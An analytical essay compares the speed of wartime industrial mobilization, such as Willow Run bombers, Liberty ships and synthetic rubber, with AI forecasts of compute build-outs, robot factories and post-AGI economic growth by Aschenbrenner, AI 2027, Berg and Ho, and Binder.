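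*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible futures. In one of them, "The Plateau", firms take years to fit AI into complex business processes because they have to customize the software, review its security and train their staff. In one of the scenario's two endings, most people have had time to adapt by 2029.

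Özcan and colleagues' scenario doesn't isolate the effect of slow institutions, because AI also stops improving much and investors lose interest. Its assumption that progress flattens by late 2026 is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that life might not return to normal even if adoption is slow, because existing AI could still change work and culture. It adds that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist.

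### Three programs that stayed slow

Many programs with money and strong motives still took far longer than planned, as one would expect if some limits survive any emergency. But few of them were slow because of natural limits.

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 with hardly any aircraft industry. In May the French premier, Alexandre Ribot, asked for 4,500 aircraft for the campaign of 1918. Congress voted $640 million in July, less than four months after the country entered the war. Two engineers had already designed the Liberty engine in less than a week, and factories built more than 13,000 of them before the war ended.

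The aircraft took much longer. Officials sent a mission to Europe to choose designs, changed their minds about several, and divided authority among boards and army offices until a reorganization in the spring of 1918. Engineers had to redraw the British DH-4 bomber to suit American factories and the new engine. American-built DH-4s first flew in combat in August 1918. By the Armistice in November, American factories had supplied only about 1,200 of the roughly 6,400 aircraft that US forces in France received.

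The main obstacle was organization. The Liberty engine suggests that American industry could move quickly once somebody had decided what to build, and by October 1918 factories were building about a thousand DH-4s a month. Some of the delay was time spent learning, which probably couldn't have been skipped, though better management could have started it sooner.

The search for an HIV vaccine is much better evidence for a natural limit. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later no vaccine has been licensed, although for much of that time governments and foundations spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the search.

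HIV mutates rapidly, covers its vulnerable parts with sugars and inserts its genes into the cells it infects. Vaccine designers usually try to imitate the immune response of people who recover from a disease, but almost nobody clears HIV naturally. The trials are also slow. One in Thailand, with more than 16,000 volunteers, began in 2003, and its 2009 results showed that the vaccine had cut infections by about 31 percent. Researchers modified the vaccine and began a large trial in South Africa in 2016, which they stopped in 2020 because the vaccine wasn't working. A more urgent program might have shortened the seven years between the two trials, but it would have reached the same result sooner. Testing more candidates at once would have helped little, because so many of them failed to produce the antibodies researchers wanted.

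Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, to finance plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. The target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987, and Congress authorized up to $20 billion for the first phase. The corporation backed only a handful of projects, and their output never came close to the target. Congress abolished it in December 1985.

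The program ended mostly because support for it faded. Oil prices began to fall after 1981, Exxon abandoned its huge shale project in Colorado in 1982, and the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for the program. The corporation was also badly run, and for much of 1984 it had too few directors to approve anything. The chemistry already worked, since Germany had fueled much of its air force from coal in the Second World War and South Africa was making motor fuel from coal in 1980. But giving up may well have been sensible, because the fuel would have cost far more than imported oil.

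### Why the successes are easier to remember

All three programs are less famous than the Manhattan Project, and this affects any estimate of how fast emergency programs usually go. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments start 40 crash programs and 10 meet their targets. If people later remember nine of the successes and three of the failures, they will put the success rate at nine in twelve, or 75 percent, when the actual rate was 25 percent.

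Failures also drop out of comparisons because they have no finishing date. An analyst who averages how long vaccine programs took from start to approval can't include the HIV program, which has been running for more than forty years. Leaving it out makes the average too low.

This bias doesn't weaken an existence proof, which needs only one success. It matters when a forecaster concludes from a past success that people usually succeed when they try hard. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, by citing the HIV vaccine to show that emergencies can't overcome natural limits and leaving out the programs that worked.

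### Limits that gave way

Critics of this view reply that many delays that once seemed fixed by nature were later shortened. In the eighteenth century, bleachers took months to whiten linen by soaking it in sour milk and spreading it on grass in the sun. Chemists then learned to bleach with chlorine, and by the early nineteenth century the job took days.

Waits for biological results have also shrunk. In the early 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration began approving HIV drugs based on patients' immune-cell counts, instead of waiting to see how many fell ill or died. Regulators could measure these counts earlier, although the disease progressed no faster than before.

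Sometimes people avoid the slow step altogether. Xerox had an extensive service network for its copiers, which rivals would have struggled to match. Dierickx and Cool describe how Canon competed without one by designing a copier that needed much less servicing. Something similar has happened with HIV. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration approved lenacapavir as a twice-yearly injection to prevent infection. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received it became infected. The drug doesn't train the immune system, and people have to keep taking it, but it meets much of the need for a vaccine.

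Given these cases, anyone who claims a limit has to identify a particular step on the critical path and give a reason to think that no other method could replace it. Saying that drug trials take years isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor now take much the same position. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says that pointing to slow clinical trials should be the start of the analysis, and that the next question is whether drug testing could be faster.

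The reply also has a weakness, because new methods take time to find. Bleachers spread cloth on grass for centuries before anyone tried chlorine, and lenacapavir arrived 41 years after Heckler's announcement. A government with two years to act can use only the methods it has or can develop in that time, but it can still decide where to look for new ones. In the ten-year program, once the ordinary work goes ten times faster, cutting its remaining time to zero would save only another seven months, while a method that halved the waiting would save two years.

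## How AI scenario writers use wartime mobilization

Some AI forecasters treat wartime speed as a minimum, because they expect superintelligence to find faster methods and run factories better than people can. Other writers cite the war for more modest purposes, either to show how much a country can spend in a hurry or to offer a model for a government program to build advanced AI. The same few programs come up in all these arguments, but evidence that a country can afford a project doesn't show how soon it could finish.

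### What a country can afford

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the world might be investing more than $1 trillion a year in AI by 2027. His chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares that sum with earlier efforts as a share of GDP.

| Effort | Share of GDP | Equivalent for the US today |
|---|---|---|
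| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% in one year | about $100 billion |
| Apollo program at its peak | 0.4% in one year | about $100 billion |
| AI investment in 2027 | about 3% in one year | $1 trillion |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | about 40% in total | about $11 trillion |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | over 60% in total | over $17 trillion |

Some rows in the list cover one year and others cover several. Ten years of AI investment at 3 percent of GDP a year would total 30 percent, which is less than British investors put into railways in the 1840s. American wartime borrowing averaged about 15 percent of GDP a year for four years. The list is good evidence that a rich country could afford the spending.

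Wartime spending is much weaker evidence about speed. Aschenbrenner writes that willingness to spend doesn't seem to be what limits the largest training clusters, the groups of linked chips used to train AI models. Companies may wait a year for chips, but they wait much longer for electricity, land and permits. The wartime figures therefore show that governments can supply money, the one input he thinks is not scarce.

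He calls the barriers to building data centers in the United States "entirely self-made". His hardest case is a cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the country's electricity production. Natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could power it, and 40 rigs, each drilling three wells a month, would finish the wells in ten months. Building the power plants would take about two years. He says climate commitments rule out gas, while permits, utility regulation and environmental review stretch projects from a few years to a decade or more.

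Aschenbrenner applies the view that delay is a choice to data centers. But by his own figures, the plants would still take two years to build if every rule were removed, and he describes building enough turbines as the harder part. His forecast for 2030 also needs dozens of new chip factories at about $20 billion each. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was not planning to expand that fast, and American rules don't explain why. Aschenbrenner suspected that TSMC did not believe the demand would be there.

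The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a review of Aschenbrenner's essays, objected that the United States was not on trend to build as much power as he proposed. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he was proposing to break the trend. A later scorecard on a personal blog, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted more than 250 gigawatts of new gas power capacity planned in the United States, but this doesn't prove him right, because developers may never finish those plants.

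### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. The program would race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do. The commission also wanted AI supplies to get the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of other customers'.

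A year later President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order required the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research, and to show the platform working on at least one problem within 270 days. This was a smaller undertaking than the race to AGI that the commission had proposed. An executive order also can't appropriate money, so the signing alone did not end decision time.

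In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) consider a US government project that pools private companies' AI chips and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo program did at its peak. They estimate that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on existing trends. The run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

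The first calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years. About 80 percent of the money buys hardware, which improves by 30 percent a year, and the chips then run for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity. That gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second calculation projects the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and assumes the project takes every such chip in the United States. That gives the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

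The $244 billion is 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the share that Aschenbrenner gives for Apollo. Berg and Ho count NASA's entire budget in the peak year, while Aschenbrenner probably counts only the moon program. Using his figure would halve the compute in their first result, but the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so this would set the project back only about six months.

Pooling the chips would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which Berg and Ho consider worth about a year. Most of the speedup in their estimate has little to do with money, since they find that the spending is in line with what American companies would soon pay Nvidia anyway. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken around five years to build, so Berg and Ho propose using gas plants already planned for 2027 or requisitioning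 electricity from existing plants.

The project would therefore be fast mainly because it took chips and power from other users, as wartime conversion took factories from car production. That can happen only once, because after one organization holds all the chips, further growth depends on how fast people can build more.

In the AI 2027 scenario, White House officials consider using the Defense Production Act to transfer other companies' data centers to the leading AI developer, which would raise that developer's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The act, a 1950 law, gives the president powers over private industry.

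Berg and Ho assume ample investment and political support, which leaves out most of the time needed to decide on a program. They also acknowledge that developers usually test ideas in smaller runs before a huge one, and that these tests take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a program and also cut off its supply of chips.

Another objection is that the program might never start. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes this objection to Aschenbrenner, who expects such a program. The Manhattan Project is a weak parallel here because only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb, while AI companies have customers and investors.

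### From cars to robots

AI 2027 uses the speed of wartime mobilization as a minimum. It predicts a conversion like the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks, but faster "because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process".

American plants build about a million cars a month. In "slowdown," one of its two endings, AI 2027 estimates that a company that bought and converted a tenth of these plants might make 100,000 robots a month, or one for every car the plants had built. The company begins in February 2028, and production is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

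At one robot per car, making a million robots a month would take every car factory in the country. That ratio may be too cautious, because the authors count self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines as robots, and a humanoid robot weighs far less than a car. The growth rate is harder to defend. Even if the company were already making 100,000 a month in February, output would have to grow tenfold in about four months, doubling about every five weeks. In the other ending, where the company never slows down to make its AI safer, production doesn't reach a million a month until the end of 2028.

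According to a footnote, this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines but plausible with AI help. AIs would watch each worker through a phone camera and explain which piece to install where, while other copies tracked every supplier's deliveries. The footnote also cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the normal time, but takes it with "a massive grain of salt". Without that doubt, the projected growth would be much faster. Berg and Ho give a little over four months for Musk's data center and 16 months for a similar project that people would normally call impressive, so the ratio is closer to a quarter.

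Besides management, the forecast depends on special economic zones that waive the usual red tape in both endings and, in the "slowdown" ending, on factory owners who are eager to sell. Not every institution keeps up in the forecast. In the race ending, new medicines get through the Food and Drug Administration at a speed that is unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow".

AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 saying that its single most likely year for AGI had been 2027 and that its median estimates were somewhat later. A later arrival would change the scenario's dates but not its claim about how fast factories could convert afterward.

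### Was management the scarce input?

The footnote's argument holds only if poor coordination caused much of the delay in wartime factories. But the scenario's main text describes a physical bottleneck, because people have to buy and assemble equipment and then produce and transport the robots.

Better coordination can reduce the time people spend waiting for parts, instructions or decisions. But by Amdahl's law, the total time can't fall below the time needed for cutting, fitting and testing until better machines or a different method make those steps faster.

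Bad management can delay a war program by months, as it did American aircraft production in the First World War. But by 1943 the United States was also short of materials, and was rationing steel, copper and aluminum among its weapons programs. Better management would have reduced waste, but could not have increased the supply of metal.

*The industrial explosion* estimates that AI direction might raise physical output about tenfold. It reports that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. It multiplies these figures, then doubles the result to account for office workers who move into manual jobs.

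The last doubling comes from extra labor rather than better management. Without it the gain is about sixfold, and the other two factors may overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they get good work out of their employees. A mobilizing government that relies on its best manufacturers, as the United States tended to in the Second World War, already has some of this gain. A severalfold improvement on wartime speed is still plausible, enough to make the wartime record a lower bound. But it is hard to see how that improvement would make output double every five weeks.

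### Robots and bombers

Car factories may suit robots better than they suited aircraft. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, including motors, batteries and sensors. But manufacturers had more experience with aircraft than they have with humanoid robots. The aircraft industry had been building planes for decades before the war, while companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by the time *The industrial explosion* came out in 2025.

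The greater difference is that a sufficiently capable robot could work in the factory that makes more robots. A bomber does not help build the next bomber, so wartime output could grow only by drawing in more workers, materials and machines from elsewhere. The war therefore offers no precedent for the growth that would come from robots building robots, and forecasters have to estimate it by other means.

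One way is to ask how long a factory would take to produce its own value in new factories. According to *The industrial explosion*, American manufacturers in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The essay prints billions, but the figures are in trillions.) If everything they added took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing capital would double in

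5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The essay then adjusts this figure. It is too optimistic because it ignores labor, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but robots that work day and night should more than compensate. Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four. The result is about a year or less, although the same appendix gives a final estimate of "a few years".

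Much of what manufacturers produce is food, medicine or clothing, which can't be used to build more factories. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power plants and construction firms on which manufacturers depend. AI 2027 makes a comparison with a similar weakness. It notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, but cars can't replace the machine tools that a new factory needs.

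Another way is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. *The industrial explosion* assumes that a $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would take five months. Binder's estimate is six weeks, mainly because his robot costs $30,000. Its work is worth only slightly more, about $263,000 a year.

Neither figure is a doubling time. A firm can buy a few more robots at today's price, but doubling the number of robots requires new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. *The industrial explosion* therefore raises its five-month figure to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

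### What the whole economy would need

Binder avoids the biscuit problem by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could mobilize again.

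The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its own output. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output, *A* the materials and wear that each unit of output uses up, and *K* the buildings and machines needed to produce it. The economy can grow at a rate *g* if

*x* ≥ *Ax* + *gKx*,

which means that output has to cover what production uses up and also supply the new capital. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies this. In an economy with a single industry, suppose that a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents and needs one dollar of capital. Then *g* is 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.6, or about 14 months.

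Binder uses American data on about 400 industries and finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job people do now, but no other new technology. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to work in extra factories, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing what wears out.

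This result agrees with the year in *The industrial explosion*, but the two estimates are not independent. The essay credits Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting its first method, and Binder's study builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work.

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Binder models the change from today's economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. The model uses energy production to represent the economy's overall size because every industry needs energy and energy production is slow to expand. With consumption held at its present level, energy production takes 4.3 years to double. Running factories around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four. The next doubling takes about two more years.

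The first doubling is slow because the country makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Converting existing buildings and equipment hardly helps. In Binder's model, dismantling any industry and reusing the parts saves a few months at most, even if an unrealistically large share of the material survives. Most existing capital is making things people need, and much of what remains is housing.

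The wartime analogy is weaker for a whole robot economy than for a first batch of robots. A government that wants more tanks can take over a car factory, because tanks are the goal. A robot economy also needs power plants, steelworks and machine tools, which converting existing factories will not produce. Conversion could therefore deliver a first batch of robots quickly, as AI 2027 describes, without making the economy as a whole grow much sooner. In Binder's model, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. At a steady million a month from the end of 2028, AI 2027's robots would reach that number about two and a half years after superintelligence arrives. Some of the difference is to be expected, since Binder's model leaves out superintelligence.

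*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* also bears on whether a share of GDP is a useful guide to speed. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a share *s* of GDP into a fully automated sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If a dollar of yearly output needs *k* dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years.

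This takes about five years with an investment of 13 percent of GDP and about twelve with 0.1 percent. An investment 130 times smaller adds only about seven years because the sector needs only seven extra doublings to catch up. If Binder is right about self-reproducing factories, wartime-scale spending would bring the change forward by some years but would not be necessary. Where factories can't reproduce themselves, as with Aschenbrenner's clusters, extra money stops helping once power or chips run short.

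In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder considers his estimates conservative, arguing that an automated economy would not keep production methods that firms designed around expensive human workers. But his model assumes a planner who invests perfectly from the first day, and he accepts that real investors might take time to start redirecting capital. No wartime government had such a planner, and most of the American examples of slow building were slow because of similar delays before anyone acted.

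### Objections and replies

A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asks who would buy all this output, since robots would push down wages while the boom pushed up the price of energy and raw materials. The reader accepts that such growth is technically possible but thinks it would take an unusual goal, such as filling the solar system with statues of a great leader.

Binder agrees that physical goods would become more expensive at first. He replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people would still want many more goods. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people without wages may want things they can't pay for. His stronger reply is that countries and companies would reinvest to avoid falling behind their rivals. In that case demand would come from governments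 and investors, much as it did in the war.

Another objection is that some tasks might still need people. Binder answers that if one task in 20 still needed a person, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This is the arithmetic of Amdahl's law with 95 percent of the work automated. It holds if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, but adding workers doesn't shorten a wait for a test result.

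Binder thinks regulation would slow the process without stopping it, because if one state or country banned the robots, another would allow them and grow rich. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The input-output tables do leave that question open, since they describe what industries could produce, not what governments would permit. Binder's argument that an explosion is likely depends on competition between states, which would have to be strong enough to overcome a widespread wish to go slower.

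Binder also dismisses slow adoption as "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair point about when the world will look different, but a less fair one about how much time people will have to adapt once AGI exists. He estimates that the first doubling takes about four years, so another four years of slow adoption would double the time available.

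## How fast factories converted to war production

The economic historian Alexander Field reports in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018) that American factories built 6,086 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,318 in 1944, an average of one every five and a half minutes that year. Much of this speed came from preparation that started well before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. People who cite the growth often date it from the attack, which makes it look as if a surprised country managed it in two or three years.

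### Before and after Pearl Harbor

Nearly all American war production came after Pearl Harbor. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field estimates that barely 5 percent of real defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war, and one in twelve of the aircraft built, came before the attack. Until then, the government rationed very little except machine tools.

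Before December 1941, engineers had already designed every American military aircraft that would see heavy use in the war, and all but four types had flown.

Much of the early demand came from abroad. France and Britain had been ordering American aircraft since 1938, and French money paid for a large extension of the Pratt & Whitney engine works in Connecticut. On May 16, 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. The United States built almost twice that many in 1944, although the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets had estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet his goal.

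After a decade of depression, companies were reluctant to build defense plants because they feared they couldn't use them once the emergency passed. Alan Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) describes how the government took over much of this risk. A law of June 1940 let the government's lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, pay for defense plants, and that August the agency set up the Defense Plant Corporation to do so. The new corporation typically owned the plant and leased it to the company that ran it. Another measure, which passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10, let companies write off the cost of new defense plants over five years.

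Nobody was clearly in charge of mobilization. Roosevelt wanted 50,000 planes, but his first advisory commission had no chairman and no power to give orders, and nobody told it which types of plane to build. In January 1941 he replaced it with the Office of Production Management, which could only advise him on priorities. The War Production Board took over a year later. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the period, counts almost four years between the creation of the first mobilization agency, in August 1939, and the last, in May 1943. Factories were already being built during those years, so planning and construction overlapped.

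The early start mattered because plants take time to build. Ethan Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that spending on aircraft factory buildings was most closely correlated with the floor space in use nine months later. Roosevelt's call came nineteen months before Pearl Harbor. If the program had started at Pearl Harbor and run at the same pace, the aircraft of 1942 would have arrived in the year to July 1944. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the attack ended many arguments, but the country could hardly have matched its 1942 output without the early start.

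### The end of car production

In 1939 the car industry used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber. As the economy recovered, people bought more cars, and by early 1941 government economists could see that there wouldn't be enough metal for both cars and weapons. Car makers resisted cuts and said that only a small part of their equipment could make weapons. Field says this claim was wrong.

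In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the government's price office, ordered a cut in car production. The Office of Production Management, which had many industrialists on its staff, objected, and Roosevelt gave it control of civilian supply. Modest cuts began in August. After Pearl Harbor the government banned sales of new cars from January 1, 1942, and production stopped on February 22. Factories sent half-finished parts and many specialized tools to be melted down.

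Seven months passed between Henderson's order and the last civilian car, and this is one of the clearer cases of a delay that people chose. Not all of that time was wasted, because some officials feared that factories would stand idle until military orders arrived, and in the summer of 1941 the military had not yet placed many of those orders.

The need for new factories also varied by product. In *Arsenal in Transition*, a study for CSBA, Chad Wanek (2026) notes that companies built trucks and jeeps mostly in converted plants, ammunition in entirely new ones, and aircraft and tanks in a mixture of the two. The car industry had made no military equipment before 1939, and the armed services kept changing the designs it was trying to mass-produce.

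After car production stopped, the government still had to decide who would get the metal this freed. In 1942 the armed services issued more top-priority ratings than suppliers could fill, so even a high rating guaranteed little. The War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan that November and put it fully into effect in July 1943, only four months before economic mobilization peaked. Every quarter the board divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among the Army, the Navy and other claimants. The claimants divided their shares among contractors, who passed them on to suppliers. This kept companies from starting more tanks than they had the steel to finish.

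Kuznets and Nathan calculated in 1942 that the goals for 1943 were more than the economy could produce, and after a bitter dispute the services cut them by more than a tenth. The two economists had been too pessimistic about aircraft in 1940, when there was time to build more factories. By late 1942, a new plant would have opened too late to add much to the next year's output.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, is probably the best-known case of a car company switching to war work. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, sketched a mile-long factory that would build a bomber every hour, according to the Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987). Ford received a first contract, for B-24 bomber parts, in March and broke ground on April 18.

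Constructing the building took less time than getting it to produce complete bombers. Some sections were making parts by September 1941, but the first complete bomber did not appear until September 1942. Ford first had to prepare its tools and find a workforce, which eventually exceeded 42,000 people. The bomber had 1,225,000 parts, and stamping them took more than 30,000 metal dies, as many as Ford would have needed for eight or nine car model changes. The Ann Arbor District Library reports that 900 people worked on the tooling designs day and night, seven days a week.

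Sorensen later recalled that Ford's Willow Run plant took two years to build and reached a bomber an hour on schedule. Reaching that rate actually took three years from the first contract. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives a rate of one bomber every 63 minutes by March 1944, when national mobilization was already past its peak.

Willow Run was a new factory built on farmland. It shows how fast a car company could learn to make bombers, but the wartime production of trucks and jeeps is a closer precedent for a forecast like AI 2027's, in which existing car plants switch to making robots.

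### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel based on a British design. A British mission came looking for American shipyards in the autumn of 1940, and Congress paid for the first 200 ships of an American program in February 1941. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, was delivered at the end of 1941, 244 days after its keel was laid. By 1943 the average was about forty days, and American yards were delivering around three of the ships a day.

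Shorter building times allowed the yards to deliver more ships from the same space. The number of ships under construction equals the rate of delivery multiplied by the time each ship takes. At three ships a day and forty days each, 120 would be under construction at once. If each ship had taken as long as the *Patrick Henry*, the same output would have required more than 700, far more than the yards had room for.

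Welders could join large sections under cover and lift them into place, which shortened the time a ship spent on the slipway. In November 1942, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel. This was a publicity stunt that no yard repeated. Workers had assembled much of the ship beforehand, and the yard gave it people and materials that other ships would normally have used.

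### Synthetic rubber

Rubber is a harder test, because the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert. It imported nearly all its rubber, mostly from Southeast Asia, and Japan cut off about 90 percent of the supply in early 1942.

The government began stockpiling rubber in June 1940 but did not agree with four rubber companies on small synthetic rubber plants until May 1941. The first of these plants produced a bale in April 1942. By then the government had multiplied its target many times over, and it spent much of that year arguing about whether to make the main ingredient from oil or grain alcohol. By 1944 American plants were making more than 700,000 tons a year, more than all the rubber the country had used in a year before the war.

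German chemists had developed this type of rubber more than a decade earlier, and American companies had worked on their own versions. The program built a large industry quickly, but it didn't have to invent the product.

| Program | Decision time | Build time | Scale-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | 10 months (May 1940 to March 1941) | 18 months (to September 1942) | 18 months (to March 1944) |
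| Liberty ships | about 4 months (autumn 1940 to February 1941) | 10 to 11 months (to December 1941) | a little over a year (to 1943) |
| Synthetic rubber | 11 months (June 1940 to May 1941) | 11 months (to April 1942) | about 2 years (to 1944) |

All three took well over two years from start to finish, and two of them took nearly four. Willow Run's decision time would be two months if counted from Sorensen's sketch instead of Roosevelt's call. But that choice doesn't affect the scale-up times, none of which was shorter than about a year.

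### How fast output doubled

If output grows from *Q₁* to *Q₂* over a time *t*, its average doubling time is

*D* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*Q₂*/*Q₁*).

For military aircraft from 1940 to 1944, this gives 12 months. A figure of 16 to 17 months is also common, and comes from starting with the roughly 12,800 aircraft of all kinds that American factories built in 1940, about half of them civilian. Both averages hide how much the growth slowed:

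| Years | Military aircraft | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 1941 | 6,086 to 19,433 | 7 months |
| 1941 to 1942 | 19,433 to about 48,000 | 9 months |
| 1942 to 1943 | about 48,000 to 86,000 | 14 months |
| 1943 to 1944 | about 86,000 to 96,318 | 6 years |

Output grew fastest before the United States had been at war for a full year, mainly because output started so low. The last row exaggerates the slowdown, since later planes were larger and the government cut its orders in 1944, partly because it was losing fewer planes than expected.

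The economy as a whole grew far more slowly than aircraft production. By official figures, real GDP rose by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, a doubling time of about five years. Aircraft production could grow faster because it took up a growing share of the economy. A product's growth rate is roughly the economy's growth rate plus the growth rate of the product's share, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. In an economy of fixed size, a product that starts at 1 percent of output can double six times, to 64 percent, but a seventh doubling would exceed the whole economy.

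In practice the limit comes much sooner, because people need food and factories need power. Aircraft purchases peaked at about a tenth of prewar GDP.

### What the factories learned

One common explanation for wartime growth is the learning curve. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed for an airplane fell by about a fifth every time cumulative output doubled. If the first plane takes *L₁* hours, the *n*th takes

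*Lₙ* = *L₁* × *n*^(−0.32).

The hundredth plane then takes about 23 percent as many hours as the first. If factories improve this way, a government can speed up learning by ordering more planes sooner.

But productivity can rise for reasons other than experience while output accumulates. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, Peter Thompson (1997) used historical records from Calship, one of the largest Liberty yards. He found that output per worker rose along with the amount of equipment, while ships became more likely to develop serious fractures, his measure of quality. Together with changes in technology and in how fully the yard used its capacity, the added equipment and lower quality accounted for virtually all of the gain. The version he published in 2001 made a weaker claim, which Ilzetzki summarizes as showing that added capital explains a large part of the growth in productivity.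 In either version, much of the improvement came from investment, which takes time to plan and install however many ships a yard has already built.

Another problem, Ilzetzki points out, is that the government tended to give orders to plants that could deliver, so plants that were already good built up more experience. In monthly records from 61 aircraft plants, he found that production lines that accumulated more output had already been more productive the year before. An ordinary learning-curve estimate would wrongly attribute that difference to experience.

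To get around this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the generals wanted more bombers, orders rose at bomber plants whether or not those plants were improving. He therefore predicted each production line's output from that month's output at all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. He found that 1 percent more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that were using their equipment most heavily at the start gained about 60 percent more in output per hour than the others.

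Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Plants under pressure switched from building planes almost by hand to using production lines. They also sent more work to subcontractors and tried harder to keep their workers from leaving or staying home. Car makers already knew most of these methods in 1940, but aircraft companies had never had enough orders to make them worthwhile. This is good evidence that ordinary speed is partly a choice, although the pressure did not fall on plants at random, and older plants were more likely to face it.

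His data also suggest that the plants were running below full capacity. He counted a plant as fully used if it ran around the clock with as many workers as on its Monday morning shift. By that standard, the median plant peaked at 52 percent at the end of 1942. Some idle hours were unavoidable because plants lacked the workers or parts to fill them, but more of either would have allowed more output from the same buildings.

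### Did mobilization make industry less productive?

Field argues that the war made American manufacturing less efficient overall. He compares 1941 with 1948, two years in which the economy was mostly at peace, and estimates total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital. With labor weighted at 0.7 and capital at 0.3, his annual growth rates give

1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) ≈ −1.4 percent,

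where the figures are for output, hours worked and capital, in that order. Productivity had grown by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941.

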